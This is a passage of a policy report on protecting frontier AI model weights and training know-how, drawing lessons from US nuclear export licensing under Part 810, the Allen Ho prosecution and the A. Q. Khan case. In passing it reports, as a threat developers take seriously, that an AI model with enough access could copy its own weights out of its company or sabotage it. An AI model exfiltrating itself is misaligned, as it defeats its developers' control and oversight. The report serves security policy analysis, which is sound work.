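# Controlling access to frontier AI model weights and training know-how: export licensing and insider-threat measures

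## What is being protected and how it can leave a company

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. Most of these companies keep their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts. A rival or a foreign government that wanted the same capability without spending as much could try to obtain the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, or the developer's training know-how, which is what the developer knows about producing a model.

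Export licensing requires a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain goods or information abroad. The United States has applied it to civil nuclear technology, including know-how, for decades, so the nuclear rules are an obvious place to look for a precedent. Insider-threat measures, such as access limits, background checks and monitoring, are meant to prevent theft or sabotage by a company's own staff. The effectiveness of both kinds of control depends largely on the physical form that weights and know-how take.

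### Weights

A language model turns a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps, over trillions of words, until the model predicts text well.

The developer then saves the weights, effectively as one very large file, usually split into several pieces and totalling hundreds of gigabytes or more for a frontier model. Copies are kept on storage systems in the data centres where the company trains, and in the memory of the chips that process customers' requests, sometimes in a cloud provider's buildings. Developers also save unfinished versions during training, in case a run crashes, and a thief could copy those too.

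Few people need to handle the weights file. Sales staff, lawyers and many engineers can do their jobs by sending the model requests, much as a customer does. The teams that train the model, make it run faster or study its internals need programs that read the weights, but they can usually run those programs inside the data centre without taking a copy. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies' internal AI models, like the employees who use them, often have access to training infrastructure, code and weights.

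The usual argument for singling out the weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), they argue that the weights combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the collected and cleaned data, and the improvements in algorithms. Someone who takes the file gets the product of all three and, in some cases, could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training cost.

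A thief cannot use model weights without advanced AI chips. Running a frontier model for one user takes a server with several of these chips, and running it for millions of users takes many such servers.

A thief who has the hardware can also ignore the developer's rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the weights, and further training can remove them. It also warns that theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That seems high as a general estimate, since Bengio and colleagues put the best freely downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The estimate is easier to defend for a model that its developer has not released. Companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before making them public. Delaney and colleagues cite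 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which staff had from 24 February 2026 and the public heard about on 7 April.

### Training know-how

Training know-how is spread across documents, code and people's memories rather than held in a single file. Part of it is a recipe that sets what share of the training text should be computer code or mathematics, which web pages to discard, how large each adjustment to the weights should be and when to shrink it, and which exercises to give the model after the main training run. Another part is infrastructure code, the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job and recovers when some of them fail. A good part is experience. If a team has tried forty ideas and thirty-five failed, a list of the failures can save a competitor months of work.

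Companies keep their training know-how in code repositories, experiment logs, design documents, chat channels, meeting recordings and the memories of the people who did the work. Researchers need it daily. A researcher who cannot read the training code cannot improve it, and one who never hears what the neighbouring team found is likely to repeat its mistakes. A company can deny most of its staff access to the weights with little disruption to their work, but each restriction on sharing know-how slows research.

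Model weights are bulky enough that moving them can attract notice, but the most valuable points of a training recipe may fit on a page. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind reported that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data, and that model size and the amount of data should grow in roughly equal proportion. If DeepMind had kept this finding secret instead of publishing it, an employee could have disclosed it in one sentence.

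Other know-how is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by doing and cannot fully write it down. An example is a feel for when a training run is going wrong. A photograph of a document does not capture this knowledge, but employees take it with them when they leave.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, show that a developer can release weights without sharing the know-how to train them. Bengio and colleagues observe that most developers who release weights hold back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with the code for running them but not the code for training them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run Llama but can't rebuild it from the download alone. A thief who stole weights would be in much the same position, with one model that becomes outdated as newer ones appear. Someone who stole know-how would have no model to run at first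 and would still have to pay for training, but could use the know-how to train successive models.

### The routes out

Weights or know-how, or the abilities they produce, can leave a developer in six main ways.

- In a licensed transfer, the company itself sends weights or technical information to a foreign customer, partner or subsidiary, with government permission where the law requires it.
- In publication, the company posts the weights for download or describes its methods in a paper. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall weights after release, because copies survive on other sites and private machines.
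- In theft by an insider, someone whom the company has let in copies files, photographs documents or records conversations for use elsewhere.
- In an outside intrusion, hackers break into the developer's systems, or into those of a supplier that holds the developer's data.
- A competitor can hire staff away. This is normally lawful, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a rival.
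- In distillation, an outsider puts large numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. US security agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports.

Some routes do not fit neatly into this list. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes attacks that try to extract or replicate a model from its responses to queries, or from side channels, which are physical traces such as the timing or power use of the machine that runs it. Like distillation, these attacks need no access to the file. Delaney and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an AI model with enough access could copy its own weights out of the company.

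### Licences, secrets and insiders

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or controlled information, to a foreign country or person. Information is included because a design can be worth more than the machine built from it. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's own country, which is called a deemed export. If an American company would need a licence to send controlled design documents to India, it also needs one to show them to an Indian engineer in its San Francisco office. The US Commerce Department's rules exempt citizens and permanent residents. The test therefore depends on nationality and immigration status, which are weak evidence of whether a given person is likely to steal.

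US federal law protects business or technical information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information does not have to be on a government list. Weights and unpublished training code can qualify, but the general skill an engineer builds up over a career does not. Trade secret law protects the owner, who may sell or publish the secret at will, whereas export licensing can forbid a sale the owner wants to make.

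An insider is an employee, a contractor or a vendor's worker with authorised access to a company's systems or premises. This report uses the term only for people, but according to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must guard against insider threats that include theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

State-directed collection means the acquisition of secrets, by any route, that a government tasks, pays for or runs. It overlaps with insider theft, which is defined by the thief's position in the company rather than by who is behind the theft. An engineer who copies files to start a company is an insider with no state involved. A military hacking unit is state-directed but has nobody inside. An employee who hands over documents under threat from a foreign intelligence service fits both categories. According to CBS News'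 *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 names nation-states and insiders as separate sources of danger. However, the filing's examples of the insider danger include people hired under a false identity and employees pressured by outsiders, and a government could be behind either.

Export licensing and insider-threat measures differ mainly in whether they rely on people's willingness to comply. To get a licence, a company says what it wants to send and to whom, then waits for an answer. An employee who copies the training code to a personal account will not apply for one. Insider-threat measures are designed on the assumption that someone with authorised access will break the rules, and are meant to make this difficult or at least visible.

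Export licensing offers some indirect protection against theft. Sending controlled technology abroad without permission is a crime, which gives prosecutors another charge, and a government can make a licence conditional on the recipient's security. But the charge usually comes after the secret has gone, and the condition works only if the recipient is willing to honour it. Insider measures do nothing to stop a board that decides to publish its company's weights or sell them abroad. Ordinary licensing and insider measures also fail to stop distillation, because the person querying the model is a customer and the weights never leave the company.

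### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. They did not take this as proof of good security. They cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and they note other breaches at leading companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. A theft could also go unreported. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the loss, and one that notices may keep quiet.

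Several intrusions became public in 2026. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that in July three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in under 72 hours, starting from its public developer forum and ending in an internal code repository. They spent less than $3,000 on AI services, and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. In October Cathedral, a start-up that sells cybersecurity, took less than 12 hours to reach Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in outside vendors' sales and personnel software. It gained access to salaries, meeting transcripts and messages about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic said that nobody had reached its code or its weights. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the intrusion is described, since Anthropic's business depends on trust and Cathedral's on demand for security.

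Infobae stresses that no model was touched in either case. That is reassuring about weights but less so about know-how, because companies keep know-how in code repositories, meeting transcripts and staff messages.

The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that later that month an unauthorised party reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. On 9 November, Fireworks announced that the early October breach had "impacted" secrets, datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims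 Journal, 2026). A Chinese account, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed.

This falls well short of the theft of a frontier model. The models belonged to Fireworks' customers and were unfinished, and "impacted" is vaguer than "copied". The early October intruders also seem to have wanted something else. 杨 describes a criminal group that steals access credentials for AI services to resell them. No report found up to early December 2026 confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier developer's model, but that may not mean no theft has happened. Fireworks said in its first bulletin, on 9 October, that it had no sign that model data was exposed, and took another month to find out otherwise.

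## How civil nuclear technology transfers are licensed: the text of the rules

An American company needs permission from the Secretary of Energy to give a foreigner unpublished knowledge about designing, building or running a nuclear reactor. Section 57b(2) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets this requirement, and the Department of Energy implements it through Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 810 is a useful precedent for AI training know-how because it covers teaching and advice as well as documents.

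The regulation sets out who must ask for permission, for what and from whom. We would need the records of applications and prosecutions to tell whether companies comply and whether the rule has kept reactor knowledge from anyone.

### The statute and its outer limit

Section 57b(2) forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in developing or producing "special nuclear material" outside the United States unless the Secretary authorises it. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched above the natural level of 0.711 per cent uranium-235. Before authorising an activity, the Secretary must find that it will not be "inimical to the interest of the United States", obtain the State Department's agreement, and consult the Departments of Defense and Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

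The statute covers knowledge because it includes the word "indirectly". Someone who teaches a foreign company to build a power reactor is indirectly taking part in making plutonium, because uranium-fuelled reactors produce some plutonium. The industry has long disliked this reasoning. Most of the current text dates from a revision published in the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), which also responds to critics. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the main trade association, had asked the department to cover only technology specially designed for producing or processing special nuclear material, such as enrichment technology. That would have exempted light-water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear power plant. The department refused on the ground that light-water reactors produce plutonium. Companies also argued that foreign vendors sell much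 the same technology, so control hurts American firms without preventing the transfers. In response, the department kept foreign availability as one factor for the Secretary to weigh in each case.

Part 810's scope is limited by its tie to a physical material. Engineering knowledge with no bearing on plutonium or enriched uranium falls outside it, however valuable. An AI rule would need some other limit, because frontier models are trained with largely the same methods as small ones.

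### What counts as technology

Part 810 covers the fuel cycle from the conversion of milled uranium onwards: purifying and enriching the uranium, making fuel, using the fuel in a reactor, and reprocessing the spent fuel to recover plutonium or uranium. It also covers heavy water production and certain accelerator-driven systems. It does not cover mining or milling and mostly excludes fusion.

Part 810 covers reactor technology if it concerns parts in or attached directly to the reactor vessel, equipment that controls the power level in the core, or equipment that holds, touches or controls the primary coolant. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the steam generator of a pressurised water reactor is covered, but the steam turbine generator of a boiling water reactor is not.

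Within these activities, "technology" means technical data or assistance required for the development, production or use of a plant or of specially designed equipment. Any one of these three purposes is enough, so a repair manual is controlled even if it would not help anyone build anything. Technical data includes blueprints, formulae, manuals, algorithms and computer codes. Assistance includes instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting, plus anything else the Secretary determines to be assistance. The Nuclear Energy Institute called the last phrase vague and wanted it deleted. The department kept it to stop anyone from escaping the rule by renaming an activity.

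As written, Part 810 covers tacit knowledge. An engineer who spends a week at a foreign plant answering questions from memory has transferred technology, even though she brought no documents. An AI rule would most need to copy this part, which is probably also the hardest to enforce because conversations leave little evidence.

Companies asked for a minimum threshold, such as a percentage of the technology's value, below which they would not need permission. The department declined and looks at the facts of each transfer. Control also does not depend on whether the owner treats the information as confidential. In training slides, the Department of Energy (2018) lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that former employees may freely share anything their old employer did not consider proprietary.

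The largest exclusion is for public knowledge. Part 810 does not apply to freely available information, technology already published or prepared for publication, or the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. In an example from the Department of Energy's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016), a university's research for a corporate sponsor is exempt if the university may publish everything, but controlled if the sponsor may first remove what it regards as trade secrets. An analysis of public information can be controlled if the analysis itself is not public.

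The boundary between exempt and controlled research is not always clear. The definition of fundamental research includes applied research, but elsewhere the 2015 notice describes applied research as the point where work becomes controlled. The department also accepts an unpublished paper as public technology if there is a clear intent to publish and the release has been "appropriately authorized", but the notice doesn't specify who must authorise it. A rule for AI with the same exclusion would mostly protect what developers already want to protect. It would have covered DeepMind's 2022 finding on model size only if the company had kept it secret.

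### Equipment, material and agreements between governments

Part 810 covers knowledge and help, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR Part 110* covers the export and import of nuclear equipment and material. A vendor shipping a coolant pump to a foreign reactor applies to the NRC under Part 110, but if it sends drawings from which a foreign firm could make the pump, it follows the Department of Energy's rules in Part 810. Part 810 generally covers the technology for making and using the items that Part 110 controls. An export that the NRC has authorised does not also need permission under Part 810, and an NRC licence for a component sometimes includes the related technology. The Commerce Department handles exports for the steam turbine side of the plant.

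Model weights would be hard to classify under this division, because they can be sent over a network like a blueprint but are a finished product like a pump.

A "123 agreement", named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, sets the terms on which the United States trades nuclear material and equipment with another country. Such an agreement can specifically authorise an activity under section 57b(1) of the Act, but ordinarily a company still needs authority under Part 810. India and China both have 123 agreements, and transfers to either still need case-by-case approval. The State Department also announced that it would negotiate memoranda of understanding on nuclear cooperation, which are less formal. In 2019 the Department of Energy clarified in its published list of questions and answers that these memoranda would neither replace Part 810 nor put a country on the list of approved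 destinations.

### General and specific authorisation

General authorisation is standing permission. The company decides for itself whether its activity qualifies, goes ahead, and reports afterwards. The Secretary grants specific authorisation case by case, after an application. Which one a company needs depends mainly on whether the destination is listed in Appendix A to Part 810.

Until 2015 the list named the countries that needed specific authorisation, and all others had general authorisation. The revision replaced it with a list of approved destinations, so a country nobody has considered now needs specific authorisation. An association of university export-control officers objected that the proposed change would reclassify 77 countries. The company EnergySolutions complained that the United States was telling countries with long, safe records that it now saw them as a potential liability.

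The Secretary places a country on the list by finding in advance that ordinary nuclear assistance to it will not harm American interests. The department considers whether the country has a 123 agreement, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material, belongs to the main non-proliferation treaties and groups, and has been a satisfactory trading partner. No single factor is decisive. In 2015, Thailand and Norway both had expired 123 agreements, but Norway stayed on the list because it was negotiating a renewal, while Thailand came off.

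Thailand is back on the list of generally authorized destinations in Appendix A of Part 810. Secretary Chris Wright signed the determination on 13 April 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 'Generally Authorized' Destination List* (2026) records its publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 14 May. The Federal Register published the final rule amending Appendix A on 16 June, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand* (2026). The same day, the Department of Energy (2026) counted 51 destinations on the list, including the IAEA. The Philippines and Singapore were added in November 2025 by the same two steps.

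A change to the list affects individuals as well as countries. When the Philippines and Singapore joined, Morgan Lewis' *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the Generally Authorized Club* (2025) advised that companies should withdraw pending applications and tell the department to end existing specific authorisations, including those for citizens of the two countries. A Singaporean engineer at an American reactor company who had needed the Secretary's approval to see a drawing no longer needed it, even though nobody had learned anything new about the engineer.

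Within 30 days of starting work under a general authorisation, the company must report what it is doing, where and for whom. It must also have the recipient's agreement not to pass the technology on to a destination or use outside the general authorisation without the department's prior written approval. Neither kind of authorisation covers work that the company knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help with a nuclear explosive.

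The rule also gives general authorisation to some activities outside the listed countries, including certain IAEA work and approved exchange programmes. Despite the name, a few of these activities still need the department's clearance. A company that wants to give safety advice to an existing reactor in India must notify the department and wait for written approval, for which the rule allows 45 days. In a radiological emergency, the company may act if the department does not object within 48 hours.

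The most sensitive technologies need specific authorisation even if the recipient is from a listed country such as Britain or Canada. These are enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water production, plutonium fuel, reactors designed to produce plutonium or uranium-233, and accelerator-driven systems for the same purpose. Some of this information also counts as "sensitive nuclear technology", which brings further legal conditions. To qualify, it must be important to designing or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. Officials judge importance against what the receiving country already knows and can do, so the same manual could qualify for one country but not another.

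An enrichment plant may be transferred only under conditions that prevent the recipient from copying it. The exporter is to share what the recipient needs for safe installation and operation and for its own regulators, and to withhold the design and manufacturing knowledge. An AI company does something similar for commercial reasons when it sells access to a model but keeps the weights and training code.

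### Foreign employees

Like the Commerce Department's rules, Part 810 controls deemed exports. Under Part 810, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export wherever the conversation takes place. U.S. permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. Hiring a foreign national does not itself require permission, so a company may employ anyone legally allowed to work in a job that involves no controlled technology.

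The Department of Energy is stricter than Commerce about people with more than one nationality. Commerce goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while Energy considers all of them, so an Iranian citizen with permanent residence in France still counts as Iranian. An Indian-Canadian who formally gives up Indian citizenship, however, generally counts as Canadian only.

There is one important exception for employees from unlisted countries. It applies to foreign nationals working at a facility that the NRC licenses, such as a power station, and the current text in eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* sets four conditions:

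- The person works lawfully in the United States for a US employer.
- The person has signed a confidentiality agreement with that employer.
- The person has permission under NRC rules to move around the facility without an escort.
- The employer reports the access to the department.

The third condition, unescorted access, provides most of the screening. To get it, an employee goes through a psychological interview, a drug test and a check of past employment. Companies asked the department to extend the exception to staff at other sites who had passed a lighter check, essentially a search for a criminal record. The department refused. It also refused to extend the exception to people who had left the plant, because access can end for many reasons, some of which bear on whether a person should still qualify for the exception.

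This is the closest Part 810 comes to an insider-threat measure because, unlike elsewhere in the rule, the outcome depends on a check of the individual as well as on nationality. An AI rule could take the same approach, but only if someone first set a screening standard for AI companies as demanding as the NRC's.

### Applying for a specific authorisation

The exporter must apply because the foreign recipient cannot. For a transfer to a foreign company, the application is a letter that identifies the applicant, any foreign owners it has, the recipient and the project. The letter also describes the technology and states its approximate value. Filing the application does not authorize the exporter to begin the transfer.

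An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs Part 810 for the department, checks that the letter is complete. One of the department's laboratories then reviews the proposed transfer independently. The official drafts a recommendation, obtains internal legal and policy approval, and sends the case to the other agencies, which should reply within 30 days.

Meanwhile, the State Department asks the receiving country's government for written non-proliferation assurances. The American embassy passes on the request, and the foreign government decides when to answer. In 2015, the department gave this as its reason for not accepting a deadline. If a deadline passed without the assurances, the department would have to reject the application and make the company start again.

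The complete file goes to the Secretary, who decides personally. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that the Secretary should be able to delegate the decision, but the department reads the Act as not allowing this. A cabinet member therefore signs every specific authorisation, even one that only gives a single employee access to a set of drawings. This procedure can handle a modest number of cases, but it is hard to see how it could keep up with research staff at an AI company, who exchange know-how every day.

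The regulation lists ten factors for the Secretary to consider. Five concern the receiving country's standing: whether it has an agreement for cooperation with the United States, has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, complies fully with that treaty, is in good standing on its other commitments, and accepts IAEA safeguards. Four more cover the controls on the transfer, its significance relative to what the country can already do, any link to an existing multinational enrichment venture, and whether the country could get the same help elsewhere. The tenth is anything else that affects American political, economic, competitive or security interests. Applicants may address these factors but are not required to.

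The company must send a report, with a copy of its authorisation, within 30 days of starting work. It must also tell the department within 30 days of finishing, stopping early or learning that the work will not go ahead. The department can demand more information at any time. The Secretary can suspend, change or revoke an authorisation for a false statement or a missing report, or because the activity now looks harmful to the United States.

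### Penalties

Anyone who wilfully violates section 57 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. If the person intended to injure the United States or to aid a foreign nation, the maximum rises to life imprisonment, a $20,000 fine, or both. Lying to the department is a separate crime. A court can also order a violator to stop.

Congress added civil penalties much later, in the defence act for 2019, and the Secretary signed the procedural rule in December 2022. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page, the maximum was $112,131 in 2022 and rises with inflation. When setting the amount, officials consider how serious the violation was, the company's record and degree of fault, its ability to pay, and whether it reported itself. The department wants such reports within 30 days of discovery. A company can contest the penalty before an administrative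 judge, and the official who makes the final decision may lower it but not raise it.

A fine of that size would mean little to a frontier AI developer. If a similar rule deterred AI companies, it would probably be because their managers feared prison or the loss of future authorisations.

### An example: a vendor and its own engineer

Suppose a US reactor vendor employs an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa as an engineer at its design office in Pennsylvania. Her manager wants to give her unpublished drawings and calculations for the pumps that circulate the primary coolant.

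The vendor first has to classify the transfer. The Department of Energy (2019) suggests five questions in a later set of slides about the exporter, the end user, the kind of technology, its origin, and its destination and use. The exporter is the vendor and the end user is the engineer. The drawings are covered because they are technical data about equipment that contains primary coolant. They come from the vendor's own American designs. The destination is India, although neither the engineer nor the drawings will leave Pennsylvania.

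Any of several small changes to the facts would remove the need for a specific authorisation. If she had a green card, she could see the drawings at once. She could also see drawings of the turbine, as far as Part 810 is concerned, or pump data that the vendor had already published. If she were Thai, general authorisation would have covered her since June 2026, and the vendor would only have to report.

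The exception for NRC-licensed facilities doesn't apply to her, because she works in a design office. If the vendor sent her to a power station and she obtained unescorted access there, the vendor could show her controlled data under that exception, but it would have to tell the department when her access ended.

So the vendor applies by letter. It describes the drawings, why the employee needs them and the company's programme for controlling technology, and encloses any confidentiality agreement she has signed. It also lists her citizenship, visa status, education, all her past jobs, every country where she has lived for more than six months, and any known ties to others in the nuclear field. She signs a statement that she will not disclose the technology without the department's written permission, and will never use it for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after she leaves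 the company.

The case then goes through the laboratory, the other agencies and the Secretary, as a transfer to a foreign company would, except that the employee's own signature replaces the assurances the State Department would otherwise seek from India. But the listed factors are still largely about India, which has an agreement with the United States and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the ten mentions the employee's honesty, her debts or her reasons for wanting the job. Officials can consider her background under the catch-all factor, and the application includes some information about it.

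While she waits, she can work on the turbine. If her manager lets her see the pump drawings early, the vendor has broken the rule and would be wise to report it within 30 days. A wilful breach could be a crime.

If the Secretary approves, the vendor receives a written authorisation with any conditions. The vendor then gives her the drawings, reports within 30 days that the work has begun, and reports again when the work finishes. By then the department has examined her passport and career and obtained her promise. Part 810 does not require the vendor to log which files she opens or to stop her from copying them to a personal account. Whether the vendor must do either depends on the conditions of the authorisation and on the control programme it described in its letter.

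## What the nuclear record shows about licensing know-how

The conditions that the Secretary of Energy attaches to an authorisation rarely concern what an employee copies. For *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 89 specific authorisations that the Secretary granted from 2008 to 2013. Eighteen covered foreign nationals working in the United States, and nearly all of those had the same five conditions, none of which required the employer to log or limit the files the person opened. The employer had to make sure that the person's passport and visa stayed valid, tell the Department of Energy if the person left, ask before changing the person's duties, report once a year, and obtain a signed promise about how the person would treat the technology.

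### Six years of applications

The Secretary denied no application in those six years, so any effect the rule had came from delay, conditions and deterrence. Companies may have dropped weak applications or never filed them, so the rule could still have prevented some exports. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid for work that would need a specific authorisation.

Reviews were slow. The department aimed to finish its first review within 30 days and took a median of 71. Other agencies also had 30 days, and their stage took a median of 105. The final stage, which had no overall target, took a median of 125. Some of the delay came from waiting for foreign governments. An application to send a computer program to a Chinese university took almost two years to get through State Department review, mostly because China was slow to give its assurances. Foreign employees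 sign their own assurances, so waiting for governments cannot explain the delays in their applications, which spent a median of 285 days in the final stage alone, more than twice as long as other applications. In one case the Defense Department restricted some foreign nationals' access, then withdrew the restrictions over a year later after looking into their backgrounds.

An engineer from India at an American nuclear plant waited 14 months for permission to do the full job, and left before it came. The 2015 revision's exception for power station staff with unescorted access might have spared the engineer the wait.

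The department had two people working full time on authorisations and six more who worked on them among other duties. They relied mainly on exporters' own reports and analysed fewer than one in ten of these in depth. Exporters submitted at least 11 notices of their own violations, mostly involving foreign nationals from India or China. Officials generally responded to violations by meeting with the company, and had never revoked an authorisation or referred a case to prosecutors. One company representative told GAO that this rewarded firms for not asking, because a firm that consults the department may have to wait for an authorisation, while one that goes ahead can later argue that the rule was unclear.

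Oversight had been a problem for decades. GAO's *DOE has insufficient control over nuclear technology exports* (1986) found that companies had sent reports abroad that contained significant information about nuclear facilities, without any review by the US Department of Energy (DOE). Average processing times rose from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400 by 2018, according to figures cited in *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose members want quicker approvals. DOE's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020) reports that the department had shortened its processing times over the previous four years.

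The busiest year in GAO's sample, 2013, had 22 authorisations. An AI developer could need that many for a single team if every foreign researcher who saw its training code required one.

### The prosecution of Allen Ho

The first prosecutions under this part of the Atomic Energy Act came after GAO's audit. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and American citizen, worked for China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-owned firm and China's largest nuclear power company. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) alleges that from 1997 he and the company arranged for engineers in the United States to advise it, without the Secretary's authorisation, on fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core and the checking of reactor software.

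Much of what Ho arranged was teaching. Consultants flew to China, gave presentations and answered lists of written questions. One former employee of an American reactor company emailed him about adding useful details "as I continue to review in my mind my past work". After another consultant helped debug software that models nuclear fuel, an engineer at the Chinese company wrote back, "You are a real good teacher for me." Ho told a potential helper in 2009 that the client wanted "to bypass the research stage".

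Part 810 defines assistance broadly in order to cover this kind of transfer. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ho wilfully arranged help without authorisation, but not that anyone had handed over a trade secret.

Ho filed no applications, so the licensing office had nothing to review that could have exposed him. The case came to light through Ching Ning Guey, one of Ho's consultants, who worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government. According to King's College London's *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*, Guey made an admission to the company's inspector general, and the FBI then became involved. The conspiracy ran through all six years that GAO audited, yet in 2014 the department told GAO that it had received no reports of illicit technology transfers.

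Ho faced a possible life sentence. In January 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation, and in August a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported that Ho and Guey were the first people prosecutors had charged under a statute then about 60 years old, and CNN (2017) still described the case as rare when Ho was sentenced.

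When the US Department of Justice announced the charges, it described the authorisation requirement as "robustly observed" in legal nuclear trade between the United States and China. That may be true, but the scarcity of prosecutions is very weak evidence about how much illegal trade occurred, because officials were hardly looking for violations.

### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch centrifuges

A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins very fast with uranium gas inside. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, near the middle. A plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn. A country with the machines can make reactor fuel or, with more passes, bomb material. In the early 1970s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were developing centrifuges together through a consortium called URENCO.

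Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to URENCO's centrifuge technology through an ordinary job. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a subcontractor of URENCO's Dutch partner, and within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The rules should have stopped him. The Dutch had classified the technology at American urging, and the treaty that set up URENCO required all three governments to agree before an outsider saw such information, according to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021). That requirement was stricter than most export licensing, but staff without full clearance still walked through the centrifuge building, which had a snack shop in it. Colleagues did not find it odd to see Khan there with a notebook, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*.

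Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975, said 30 years later that he had heard that year that Khan was stealing enrichment secrets. In Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he says that the CIA preferred to let Khan go and follow him. This is one politician's recollection, and it would explain why nobody arrested Khan, but not why nobody enforced the rule on foreigners' access for three years.

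Khan went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the breach, and the prime minister declined to discuss the findings of a confidential Dutch report (Hansard, 1980). According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a secret official report of July 1979 had found that Khan was able to copy the 4-M, then a highly advanced design. A Dutch court convicted him, but a higher court overturned the verdict.

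Pakistan could not build a working plant from the designs alone because its industry could not make many of the parts. Khan's buyers therefore went to European suppliers. They bought special steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum valves and gas-handling equipment in Switzerland, and, in Britain, inverters to control motor speed. Some of these parts needed no licence at the time because governments' control lists did not yet name them. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, vd Keur and colleagues, 2004) describes help from Khan's former teachers and colleagues, some of it unwitting.

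Even with the designs and the purchases, Pakistan needed years to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. It enriched its first small amounts in about 1978 and, by most estimates, had enough by the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after Khan's return. A report from TNI, a research institute in Amsterdam, notes that Pakistan's first nuclear test came in May 1998. Pakistan was responding to Indian tests a few weeks earlier, so that date doesn't show when it was first able to test.

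In 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, so one lapse at a Dutch subcontractor had helped those three countries, as well as Pakistan, towards enrichment.

### Why one country's licences were not enough

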